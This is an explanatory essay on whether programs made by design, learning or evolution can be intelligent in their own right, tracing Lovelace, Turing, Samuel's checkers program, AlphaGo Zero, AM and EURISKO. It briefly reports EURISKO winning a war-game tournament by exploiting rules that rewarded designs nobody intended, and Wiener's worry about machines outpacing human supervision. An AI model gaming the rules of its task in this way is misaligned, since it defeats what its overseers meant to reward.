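# Can a designed or evolved program be intelligent in its own right?

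## The question, the two arguments and Turing's first replies

A sceptic may grant that a computer program can win at chess, prove a theorem or hold a conversation, and still deny that it is intelligent in its own right. Two arguments support this denial. According to the origin argument, the program's abilities belong to the person who designed it, much as a clock's accuracy is the clockmaker's achievement. According to the operator-meaning argument, the program's symbols mean something only because people interpret them, as the hands of a clock tell the time only to someone who can read a dial. An operator is a person who runs a system and reads its outputs.

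The origin argument comes from a remark Ada Lovelace made in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) about a machine that nobody finished building. The English mathematician Alan Turing answered it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), partly by proposing a machine that would learn from a teacher instead of being fully written by a programmer. Researchers have since produced many programs through machine learning and artificial evolution, so both arguments can now be considered against cases that neither Lovelace nor Turing could examine.

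### What "intelligent" can mean

People who disagree about whether a program is intelligent often have different properties in mind. One is skill at solving problems, which an outsider can measure. Another is having states that mean something to the system itself. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about milk only through the shopper who wrote it. The shopper's wish for milk seems to have original intentionality, meaning that it is about milk whether or not anyone else interprets it. A third property is consciousness, or felt experience.

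*Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, makes similar distinctions. The "weak AI" hypothesis is that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and the "strong AI" hypothesis is that such machines would actually be thinking. Some objections to strong AI concern experience and others concern intentionality. Whether a machine is conscious is also a separate question from whether it can solve problems. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sorts objections to conscious computers by level, and those at level 1 rest on the claim that consciousness requires some problem-solving capacity that digital systems lack. A person can reject every objection of that kind and still doubt on other grounds that computers are conscious.

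Turing thought that nobody had to solve the mysteries of consciousness before asking whether machines think. Consciousness matters to the two arguments only where a claim about it depends on who gives a computation its meaning. Oxenberg, however, does not separate intelligence from consciousness. In *Why Computers are not Intelligent*, he counts a being as intelligent to the extent that it can "knowingly make decisions for the fulfillment of a purpose". Because the definition includes "knowingly", skill alone could never be enough, and his conclusion that computers are not intelligent could be true even if they could solve any problem.

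### Programs, searches and training

A program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out. Turing explained the idea by comparing the machine to the human clerks who were originally called "computers". A clerk follows a book of rules and may not depart from it. In the machine, a table of instructions held in the store replaces the book. Turing's example of an instruction is 6809430217. The last two digits, 17, specify the operation, and the rest give two positions in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. Other instructions are conditional, such as jumping to a different part of the table if a certain position contains 0. A fixed list can therefore produce very different behaviour on different inputs.

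A parameter is an adjustable number in a program. For example, a spam filter might add up points for suspicious words, and the number of points for "lottery" would be a parameter. A person can choose that number, or a procedure can adjust it slightly after each mistake, which is close to the simplest form of learning.

A search is a procedure that tries candidates until one passes a test. Turing's example is finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Someone who tries 51, 52 and so on finds the answer, 81, on the thirty-first attempt. One could also draw numbers at random, which avoids keeping track of earlier tries but risks repeating some.

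The test in that puzzle gives only a yes or a no. A fitness function gives each candidate a score, so the search can keep and vary the better ones. Suppose the score is the gap between the number and the square of its digit sum, with smaller gaps better. Then 60 has a gap of 24, 61 a gap of 12 and 62 a gap of only 2, but 63 has a gap of 18. A search that starts at 60, moves one number at a time and accepts only improvements would stop at 62 and never reach 81. Whoever picks the score and the permitted moves strongly influences what the search can reach, and can do so without knowing the answer. Genetic programming applies the same idea to whole programs, breeding them by repeated scoring, selection, mutation (random change) and crossover (exchange of parts).

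A language model is a neural network, in effect a formula with billions of parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted to predict text. Developers usually then train it further, on people's feedback or on tasks. The things a designer fixes in advance are called the settings, and they include the form of the network, the training rule and the training text. The model's abilities also depend on the values of the parameters, which are set by training and not written by anyone.

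### Lovelace's remark and the origin argument

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was to be a mechanical general-purpose calculator, controlled by punched cards like those that set the patterns on a Jacquard loom. Lovelace translated an account of it from French and added seven notes. The result was her only scholarly publication, according to *An Enchantress of Number?*. She opened the last note, Note G, by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow a mathematical analysis, she wrote, but not anticipate any new truth.

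Lovelace credited the engine with rather more in her other notes. In Note F she stressed that it could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, as long as people knew the series of operations. She even imagined inventing laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, to get results "we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement. In Note A she suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a form it could handle. So she accepted that the engine could tell people things they did not know, but denied that it could discover a truth unless somebody had first supplied the steps.

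The remark entered the modern debate through Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and computing pioneer. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, recounts how Hartree wrote to the *Times* in 1946 that the new machines could do only what "the operators who set them up" instructed, and then in 1949 quoted Lovelace in support. Hartree did leave open whether someone might one day build equipment that would think for itself. The general argument, which Arthur Samuel, the author of an early checkers program, later restated, does not. In steps, it goes:

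- O1. What a program will do with any given input follows from its instructions alone (parameters included).
- O2. A designer supplied those instructions, and where a procedure of the designer's produced some of them, the designer supplied those too.
- O3. An ability that follows from what a designer supplied belongs to the designer and not to the program.
- Conclusion: a program's abilities belong to its designer.

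The second half of O2 deals with learning. Oxenberg imagines a program X that writes a program Y, which runs and writes a slightly altered X, and so on, with each alteration depending on input, so that the pair gets steadily better at some task. He replies that the whole thing is still a product of human thought, and that the more intelligent it seems, the more human intelligence must have gone into it. But that last claim is empirical. A short learning procedure might produce a very capable program, and the program's skill would then not reflect the effort that went into designing it.

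O3 is a claim about credit, and engineering alone cannot settle it. *Philosophical Foundations* compares two cases. Chemists accepted Friedrich Wöhler's synthetic urea as urea because it had the right physical properties. But a chemically perfect copy of Château Latour would not be Château Latour, because the wine has to come from the right place by the right process. Under O3, intelligence also depends on its origin. Someone who thinks of intelligence as skill at solving problems will judge a program by what it can do, as chemists judged urea by its properties, and will not care who made it.

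### The operator-meaning argument

Lovelace also supplied a good description of the fact from which the operator-meaning argument starts. To a mathematician, she noted in Note E, a plus sign signifies a relation between quantities. As far as the engine is concerned, it represents the turning of a prism that brings a new card, with its own pattern of holes, against a set of levers. The levers respond to the holes, and addition as such plays no part. The argument builds on this:

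- M1. A program works on the physical form of its symbols, never on what they stand for.
- M2. Physical form does not settle what a symbol stands for; an interpretation does.
- M3. Only people, as designers or operators, supply that interpretation.
- M4. A system whose states mean something only under other people's interpretation is not intelligent in its own right.
- Conclusion: no program is intelligent in its own right.

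The most famous related argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Someone who means only problem-solving by "intelligent" will reject M4 at once. For everyone else, the argument depends mainly on M2 and M3. Human brains also work by physical form, one nerve impulse setting off another, yet human thoughts are presumably about things. A defender of M3 must therefore explain what brains have that programs could not get.

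Turing did not reply directly to this argument in his paper, and in two remarks he came close to conceding its starting point. He distinguished errors of functioning, which are mechanical faults, from errors of conclusion, such as typing a false equation. He granted that errors of conclusion can arise only once the output has been given a meaning. He also said, when describing a machine solving an equation, that the subject matter of its operations means something "at least to the people who deal with it".

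### Turing's answers to Lovelace

Turing had several replies to the origin argument. One was that Lovelace had evidence only about the machines of her day. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. If any such machine can think for itself, the engine could have been programmed to match it. This is correct, but it leaves open the large question of whether any such machine can think for itself.

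In another reply, to O3, Turing wrote that nobody can be sure their own original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. If abilities always belong to whoever supplied their source, then a pupil's discoveries belong to the teachers. Defenders of the origin argument can answer that a teacher does not design a pupil, and that nobody designed the pupil's brain, which is a product of genes and natural selection. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend on there being a designer, so a program that arose without anyone aiming to produce it would be a serious test.

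Turing's best-known reply is that "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," which he blamed on his own hurried calculations. This is a weak refutation, because Lovelace had already allowed for unexpected results, and surprise is a fact about the observer. A pocket calculator surprises anyone who has guessed a long multiplication wrong, but nobody considers it original for that reason. Oxenberg likewise argues that when a program is too complex for its author to predict, this shows only the limits of the author's foresight. Turing expected this sort of resistance and gave a better argument. He said people assume that as soon as a fact is before the mind, all its consequences are there too, and so they see no merit in working them out. Euclid's theorems were "put in" with his axioms in the sense that they follow from them, but not in the sense that writing down the axioms meant finding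 the theorems, and we give credit to those who find them.

Turing sharpened this in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951. Lovelace had said that the engine can do whatever we know how to order, but a machine is not limited to what we know how to order. It does only what we order, short of a fault, but we need not know what our orders will lead to, just as a gardener need not understand germination for the seed to come up. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it, though the talk gives no argument that would compel a holder of O3 to agree. People still answer the objection by looking at results. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) proposes, in Turing's spirit, to ask whether a language model produces novel, informative and useful insights, which tests skill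 but leaves open whose skill it is.

### The child machine

Turing's most constructive reply was a plan for building such a program. He estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, at which rate a program able to pass for a human in conversation might take sixty people fifty years. So he suggested writing a program for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. He expected the first attempt to be poor, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can think of a change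 likely to fix it. He had already written of "genetical or evolutionary search" in a 1948 report, which Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming.

Education would include rewards and punishments. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal would make them more likely. Turing thought the machine would also need instruction in some language, since rewards alone carry little information. He had built such a machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the machine, as is true of people who train language models today.

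The plan seriously weakens the idea of a programmer who dictates every step. It does less against the second half of O2, because in Turing's own table a person's judgement takes the place of natural selection, so a human still decides what counts as good. In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing also warned that one could easily arrange a machine's experiences so that it built itself into a form someone had intended all along, and he called this "a gross form of cheating". By that standard, it is not enough to know that a program learned; we also need to know how much of the result its teachers had already fixed. This kind of education also does not answer the operator-meaning argument, unless being taught or selected can itself give a state a meaning.

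### From hand-written to evolved

Humphrys's *Continuum of Autonomy* ranks machines by how much people fix in advance. The ranking starts with programs designed entirely by hand, followed by programs that tune a few parameters while running, then those that search for solutions, those that learn from examples with known answers, and those that learn from occasional rewards. Next is evolution under an explicit fitness function, then artificial life, where no one writes a fitness function and survival depends on the dynamics of the environment. Near the far end, people design only the laws of physics, and at the very end even the laws evolve. As people fix less, they do less work and have more hope of getting something they could not have designed, but they also wait longer, run a greater risk that only something simple emerges, and understand the product less well.

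A determined defender of O2 can apply it to almost the whole range, since somebody always wrote something the program depends on. But "supplied by the designer" means less and less further along the range. The cases below fall at different points on it, and each challenges a particular premise.

| Case | What people supply | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | The rules, a search and a way of adjusting parameters | O3: the ability belongs to the designer |
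| AM and EURISKO | Hand-written rules for forming and judging concepts | O2: what a procedure produces, its designer supplied |
| A logic gate that computes AND or OR | The whole circuit | M2: form does not settle meaning |
| A coin-testing machine moved to Panama | The whole machine, and later a new job for it | M3: only people supply meaning |
| Koza's genetic programming | Primitives (the basic parts for building programs) and a fitness function | O2 |
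| Dawkins's Weasel and Avida | A target phrase in Weasel; a world with rewards in Avida | O2 |
| Thompson's evolved chip | A reconfigurable chip and a fitness function | O1: behaviour follows from the instructions alone |
| Self-copying programs from random code | An instruction set and the rules of a small world, but no goal | O2 and M3 |
| AlphaEvolve and self-rewriting agents | A way of scoring results, and language models that propose changes | O2 |
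| Language models that settle open problems | A network, a training rule and a great deal of human writing | O3 and M3 |

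## Samuel's checkers program: can a program outdo the person who wrote it?

Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM in the 1950s that learned to play better than he did. The program tests premise O3 of the origin argument, that an ability belongs to whoever supplied the instructions behind it. Samuel could not have given the program a skill he lacked, so if its skill was still his, it was his in some less obvious sense.

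### How the program chose a move

A player loses at checkers (draughts in Britain) when they have no legal moves left, usually because the opponent has captured all their pieces. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play to the end would involve about 10^40 choices. His program instead looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 where captures were pending, then scored the positions it reached.

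The program then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would pick the reply that was worst for the machine. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +9 and −4, and the replies to move B lead to +2 and +3. The program chooses B, because a competent opponent would answer A with the reply worth −4.

Samuel wrote procedures that measured features of a position, such as mobility (how many squares a side can move to) or control of the centre. Each feature's value was the difference between the two sides. To score the position, the program multiplied each value by a weight and added up the results, so a feature with a negative weight counted as a drawback. Samuel supplied 38 features, some of them combinations of two simpler ones, and the program used 16 at a time.

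It also counted pieces, and Samuel fixed the sign of that term himself because the sign determined which direction the program treated as winning. He noted that with the sign reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

### How it learned

To improve its weights, the program needed a standard for judging its scores, but the only one available was the score it was trying to improve. Samuel therefore used look-ahead, because a score based on positions several moves later is usually more reliable than one based on the present position alone. At each turn, the program compared the score it had saved on its previous turn with the score from a new search. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggests that the earlier position was better than its score, so the features that counted in its favour deserved more weight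 and those that counted against it deserved less.

The program made these changes indirectly. For each feature it kept a record C, between −1 and +1, of how well the sign of the feature's contribution had matched the sign of delta. After each comparison it updated the record:

C(new) = C(old) + (s − C(old)) / N

Here s is +1 if the signs matched and −1 if they did not. N starts at 16 and rises to at most 256, so the records of long-used features change slowly. The program then set the weights from the records, giving the feature with the largest record a fixed maximum weight. If that record was between n and n+1 times as large as another feature's, the other feature's weight was the maximum divided by 2^n.

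Here is an invented example with only two features and equal numbers of pieces. Mobility has a record of 0.45 and the maximum weight, 8. Centre control has a record of 0.16. Since 0.45 is 2.8 times 0.16, n is 2, and centre control gets a weight of 8/4 = 2. The machine is behind by 1 on mobility and ahead by 3 in the centre, so the position scores 8 × (−1) + 2 × 3 = −2. On the next turn a search returns +5, so delta is 5 − (−2) = +7.

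Mobility had counted against the position, so its record falls to 0.45 − 1.45/16 = 0.36. Centre control had counted in favour, so its record rises to 0.16 + 0.84/16 = 0.21. The larger record is now only 1.7 times the smaller, so n is 1 and the weight on centre control rises from 2 to 4. The original position would now score −8 + 12 = +4, close to what the search found. With 16 features, a single update would rarely fit this well, but over many moves the scores should agree better with what happens later in the game.

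The program did much of its practice by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights after each move. The other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game and copied Alpha's weights if Alpha won. When Alpha had failed several times (usually three), the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. This was a crude way to escape from weights that no small change would improve. The number search in the earlier example stopped at 62 for the same reason.

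### The program's record

Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Over one early series of 28 practice games, its play improved from extremely poor to what people described as "better-than-average". He deliberately gave it no standard openings. Samuel was not hard to beat, though, and he admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the programmer was "not a very good checker player".

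Its most famous result was a win in 1962 over Robert Nealey, whom IBM promoted as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an unflattering account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led the team behind the checkers program Chinook. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966. In the game, he turned a drawn position into a lost one by giving away a king. The program then made a blunder that would have let him draw, but he missed it. In a rematch by post the following year, Nealey won one game and drew five.

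Masters beat the program easily. Samuel reported that in 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games played by mail, though the program drew one hurried game across the board. Schaeffer writes that the program lost all eight games in a 1966 match, four to Hellman and four to his challenger, Derek Oldbury. A later program, Chinook, became the first to win a human championship, and in 2007 its Alberta team solved the game. According to the University of Alberta's *Project Milestones*, perfect play leads to a draw.

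O3 is in trouble even if the program was only a decent amateur, because the person who wrote it was a worse one.

### The exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the program as evidence that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. He argued that a machine with fixed weights plays rigidly, but one that revises its weights using past games can come to beat its programmer, which he estimated would take 10 to 20 hours. He granted that the list of factors such a machine could consider might be rigid, but he still found originality in its tactics and even in how it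 weighted its strategy.

Wiener's main concern was safety. Even if people could eventually understand everything a machine does, they might do so too late to intervene.

Samuel replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his answer. He argued that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", barring the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel wrote that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's.

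Samuel had not softened his view two decades later, when he described Wiener's worries about automation as "an almost paranoid obsession" in draft comments (Samuel, 1981). Yet in the same drafts he expected computers to take over many tasks once thought reserved for people. He denied that machines have purposes of their own but had no doubts about how capable they could become.

To some extent, the two men were arguing about different things. A program could outplay its programmer and act too fast for anyone to supervise, as Wiener said, and still have only the aims the programmer gave it.

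### What Samuel put in

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" might mean that everything the program does follows from its instructions and inputs. That is true of the checkers program, but its results were "put in" only in the sense that Euclid's theorems, in Turing's example, were put in with his axioms. The claim might also mean that the programmer had already supplied whatever the program ended up with. By Samuel's own description this is false, because he gave the program a list of features whose "correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified".

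There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 features from 38, even before assigning weights, and Samuel did not know which were good. The program did not settle quickly on a set of weights. During the 28 practice games, at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel supplied the rule for finding weights, but the weights it found depended on how checkers works and on the games the program played, neither of which he had worked out in advance.

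A defender of O3 could argue that whoever supplies a learning rule deserves credit for everything the program learns with it. By that standard, Hellman's genes, teachers and culture would deserve the credit for his championship, and a pupil's teachers would deserve the credit for the pupil's discoveries. Turing made a similar comparison with teaching in his reply to Lovelace.

Samuel brought in the will because he anticipated that his reasoning might apply to people as well. He accepted in effect that it would if human actions were mechanical. His argument therefore needs people to have a will that is not mechanical, and a checkers program can't show whether they do. Bringing in the will also changes the machine's supposed defect. If the defect is the lack of a will, the argument no longer depends on who wrote the program, because a program that nobody designed would have the same defect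 and a designed being with a will would not.

Samuel had a better case about aims. The program tried to win because he had fixed the sign on the piece count, and learning could not change it. A person who has learned to win at checkers can decide to lose to a child, or to give up the game. The program's goal was Samuel's in a fairly plain sense, but its skill did not come from him, since he lacked that skill himself.

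### Bounded by its parameters

Samuel called his features "parameters", a word that now usually refers to the adjustable weights. His list of features put two limits on what the program could learn.

One was that the program could not take account of anything the list left out. Two positions with the same value on every feature get the same score whatever the weights are. The other came from adding the features up. Suppose that having either feature A or feature B alone is good but having both is bad. To score "A alone" above "neither", the program must give A a positive weight. To score "B alone" above "both", it must give A a negative weight. No weight can be both, so no amount of practice can make a weighted sum rank these positions correctly. Looking ahead may compensate for the mistake if the bad consequences turn up within a few moves, but the score itself stays wrong.

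Samuel knew this and partly remedied it by combining features. A feature for "A present and B absent", for instance, can have its own weight. But combining every pair of his 27 simple features in this way would have taken 1,404 extra terms, and the program could use only a few at a time. Those terms would still have left out interactions among three or more features.

In his 1967 paper, Samuel measured how much the weighted sum limited the program by comparing it with a method that grew out of a proposal by a student, Arnold Griffith. This method sorted the features into small groups and kept a table for each group, with a separately learned score for every combination of feature values. Further tables then combined the results. Both methods used the same 27 features and learned from the same recorded master games.

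After about 50,000 moves, the weighted sum rated roughly 63 percent of the alternatives below the master's move, and another 130,000 moves did not improve this figure. The tables reached about 74 percent. Samuel reported these results as 0.26 and 0.48 on a scale from −1 to +1. The gap came from the form of the score, so more practice could not have closed it.

The tables levelled off too. Samuel still used a "man-generated list" of features, which depended on what he could think of and what expert players could tell him. He found that the experts mostly couldn't put their knowledge into words. In 1959 he had suggested trying to get the program to generate its own features, but by 1967 he thought that goal was as far off as ever.

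This limit is real and is the part of the origin argument that holds up best against Samuel's program. But although it restricts which skills a program can acquire, it does not show that the designer already had the skills the program did acquire.

### Loosening the bound

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for the board game Go, used no hand-written features. Its input was little more than the current and recent positions of the stones. A neural network with many layers turned this into suggested moves and an estimate of who would win. Training adjusted every layer, so the network developed its own ways of measuring a position.

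The learning signal was similar to Samuel's delta. A search guided by the network usually found better moves than the network did alone, so training adjusted the network to match the search's choices and to predict the actual results of the games. The program learned from no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A successor, AlphaZero, used nearly the same procedure to learn chess and shogi as well as Go.

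A layered network can represent the "either but not both" preference, which a weighted sum cannot. Any network of fixed size still has limits, but its designers no longer decide which ideas about the game it may use. They supplied the rules, the aim of winning, the form of the network, the search and the rule for learning. They did not supply human concepts of Go or human examples, so they cannot be credited with its play on those grounds.

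Machines have since taken over part of that last item. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that they had found a learning rule by machine search. Many programs learned by playing video games, while a separate network set the targets towards which each program adjusted its predictions and choices. The search then altered that network to improve the programs' scores. The resulting rule beat the best hand-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games not used in the search.

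Samuel's phrase about rules specified by the programmer does not fit this case well, because no programmer specified the rule by which these programs learned. People did write the procedure that searched for that rule, and they chose the games and what counted as a good score. A defender of O2 can therefore say that the designers supplied the learning rule by supplying the search. But under that broad reading, O2 means only that people started the process, and the claim that the resulting skill belongs to them depends entirely on O3.

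## AM and EURISKO: hand-coded programs that produced their own concepts

Samuel wanted his checkers program to invent its own features but never managed it. Nine years after Samuel's second paper, Douglas Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that started from simple ideas about sets and went on to define numbers, multiplication and primes. Lenat had written all of its starting rules by hand, but he had not written a definition of a prime number. Under premise O2 of the origin argument, he still supplied that definition, because whatever a designer's procedure produces counts as the designer's.

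### Concepts, rules and an agenda

AM stored each concept as a frame, a form with named blanks called "facets". The facets included a definition, examples, generalizations and a number rating the concept's worth. Lenat gave AM 115 starting concepts, such as sets, lists, union and equality, and left most of their facets empty. He included nothing about numbers or proof.

AM only filled in or checked facets of concepts, sometimes creating new concepts along the way. About 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, guided it. If AM found very few examples of a concept, one rule proposed generalizing it. If some but not most examples of X were also examples of Y, another rule created a concept for the things that were both.

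AM's rules added proposed tasks to an agenda, each with rated reasons for doing it. To rank a task, AM took the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, then multiplied it by a weighted average of the worth of the action, the facet and the concept, with half the weight on the concept. Reasons rated 200, 100 and 100 combine to about 245, only 21 more than the first two alone, so many weak reasons could not easily outrank a strong one. AM carried out the top task, which often added new tasks, and then took the next. Its only goal was to work on whatever its rules rated most interesting.

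### From sets to primes

In the run Lenat thought was probably the best, AM's path to arithmetic began when it had great difficulty finding examples of equal structures. This triggered a rule for generalizing the concept of equality. AM weakened the definition in several ways, and one version held between any two structures with the same number of elements.

AM then applied Canonize, one of the operations it started with, to the strict relation and the looser one. Canonize looks for a standard form, such that two structures are the same size exactly when their standard forms are equal. The form it found replaces every element with the symbol T, so a collection of a cat, a dog and an owl becomes (T T T), as does any other collection of three things. The person watching the run, whom Lenat calls the user, renamed these collections "Numbers".

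AM produced addition by restricting an existing operation, merging two collections, to these new objects. For example, merging (T T) with (T T T) gives five Ts. For multiplication, AM replaced each T in one collection with a copy of the other collection and merged the copies. It then inverted multiplication, which gives all the ways of factoring a number. For 12, these are 12 itself, 2 × 6, 3 × 4 and 2 × 2 × 3. AM used the factorings to define an operation that lists a number's divisors.

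Another rule was to look at extreme cases, so AM searched for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one, but many with two, such as 13, and some with three, such as 49. Every number it found with three divisors was the square of a number with two. Under AM's rules, this pattern was too unlikely to be a coincidence, so AM raised the rating from 100 to 600 for numbers with two divisors. The user typed in the name "Primes" for them.

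AM later conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It could not prove either. AM defined about 200 concepts. Lenat judged about 130 of them reasonable to explore and about two dozen significant. The rest were "real losers", such as the set of even primes, which contains only the number 2.

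### Did Lenat put the primes in?

There is a good case that Lenat built paths to AM's discoveries into its heuristics. His thesis explains how to find heuristics by working backwards from a known discovery, using prime numbers as the example. A rule about extreme cases leads from divisors to primes, a rule about inverses leads from multiplication to divisors, and so on back to sets. AM ran such rules forwards. Lenat warned that an author who already knows a concept might unconsciously encode a path to it. When he removed equality from the starting concepts, AM never reached numbers. Finding rules this way is uncomfortably close to what Turing called cheating, which is arranging a machine's experiences so that it arrives where someone intended.

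But Lenat refused to add rules that would help with only one discovery, and the rules he did write also worked in plane geometry. When he gave AM some basic geometric concepts and no new rules, it produced the ideas of congruent and similar triangles. AM's discoveries also did not depend on finely tuned settings. When he gave every starting concept the same worth, AM made largely the same major discoveries, but each took about three times as long.

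The best evidence against O2 is AM's concept of numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat had never come across. He considered the time AM spent on these numbers a waste, but AM found a regularity in how they factor. He later learned that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined them in 1915 and found the same regularity. Lenat probably set AM up to reach primes, but he can't have done so in the same way for a concept he didn't know. He can be said to have supplied this one only because he supplied the rules.

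### What the names added

AM's printed output makes the program look more knowledgeable than it was. Lenat "touched up" the wording of the excerpt in his thesis. He wrote "numbers with 2 divisors" for what AM had defined as the numbers that its divisor operation sends to a two-element set. AM's reasons were English sentences, but it could only check whether two of them were identical. Its remark that Goldbach's conjecture would be "cute but useless" sounds like a mathematician's judgment, but the explanation it printed was that primes had come from divisors, while the conjecture was about addition.

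The name "primes" makes a reader think of centuries of number theory, but AM had only a definition, some examples and a rating. Collections of Ts still add and multiply correctly whatever anyone calls them, so their number-like behavior doesn't depend on the name. Whether they are *about* numbers without a reader to interpret them is a question for the operator-meaning argument.

The user may also have influenced the search. According to a discussion of *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, one of AM's rules raised the priority of any task involving something the user had recently mentioned. If naming a concept counted as mentioning it, a person who recognized primes and named them also raised the priority of tasks involving primes. Lenat wrote that AM received no help in its best run, but his list of its tasks records that the user supplied efficient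 methods for finding square roots, factorings and divisors.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique also titled *AM*, complained more broadly about AI research built on impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear. They used AM as an example and called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The thesis described a very simple procedure in which AM took the top task, collected the relevant rules and ran them, but the printed rules did not always fit this description. For instance, some had conditions about what other rules had already tried, and the thesis did not explain how AM kept track of that.

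Lenat conceded that the write-up had been sloppy in places and agreed that the field needed better standards of reporting. He maintained that the basic procedure was as he had described it and that the complications lay inside the rules. The thesis lists 242 rules, but he had often written several as one block of code, so he later counted about 150, some of them very big. Because the rules were tangled together, he could not easily measure what each one contributed, which anyone would need to know to judge how much of the result he had built in.

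The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. This is a little harsh on Lenat, who ran several experiments on AM and kept returning to the question of why it worked, although there were no independent tests. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) considered Lenat's persistence unusual in a field that tended to drop projects after brief fame.

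### Why editing Lisp produced mathematics

AM's discoveries dwindled as it moved away from its starting concepts. It had plenty of heuristics about sets and operations but none written for primes, so it fell back on heuristics too general to be much use. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the apparent cause was AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to have it explore heuristics as well.

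This turned out to be much harder than Lenat expected, and from the difficulty he learned why AM had worked. AM's definitions were small programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and AM made new concepts by editing them. In Lisp, one can define two lists as equal, roughly, if their first elements are equal and the remainders of the lists are equal. Two crude edits to this definition each give a sensible mathematical idea. Deleting the test on the first elements leaves only a check that both lists run out at the same time, which is the relation "same size". Deleting the test on the remainders instead gives "same first element".

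In *EURISKO*, Lenat attributed this high "hit rate" to a deep relationship between Lisp and mathematics, which John McCarthy, Lisp's inventor, had built into the language. Heuristics have no such relationship with Lisp. Applying the same kinds of edit to a useful heuristic written as a large lump of code almost always made it useless or worse.

The explanation also answers part of the critique. The obscure passages that Ritchie and Hanna had picked out dealt largely with how AM wrote and tested small pieces of Lisp, which Lenat now considered a basic source of AM's power. This complicates the origin argument. Much of what made AM productive did come from a designer, but that designer was partly McCarthy, who created Lisp, and Lenat had used the language without understanding what it contributed to AM.

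### EURISKO and the fleet tournaments

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated heuristics as concepts. He designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of slots (his new word for facets), with separate slots for conditions, actions and descriptions. For example, one of EURISKO's rules was to split an agenda into about three parts if it held more than four times as many tasks as the average agenda. Changing "four" to "five" gives a rule that still makes sense. Lenat reported that with this language, simple edits usually gave meaningful variants again.

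Each kind of slot was also a concept, so EURISKO could invent new kinds. It stored its own control procedure in this form and could rewrite it, but doing so "always resulted in bugs". Lenat tried the program in eight areas, including number theory, the design of three-dimensional computer chips and the search for better heuristics.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game from the *Traveller* series in which players design fleets of spaceships under elaborate rules. The program designed fleets and tested them against each other in simulated battles. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* reproduces Eric Drexler's account of the 1981 national tournament, where the other players laughed at the program's strange fleet and then lost to it. Lenat said nobody connected with the program had played the game or seen it played. The organizers changed the rules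 for 1982, and EURISKO's fleet won again.

Later descriptions of the winning fleet differ on whether the ships were heavily armoured or had no defences. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of the rule changes, describes the successful ships of 1981 as "Rocks" armed with nuclear missiles, not the sleek wedge-shaped ships many players had expected to win. Some games had run for more than 400 turns without a result. The rules evidently rewarded ugly designs that experienced players had tended to overlook.

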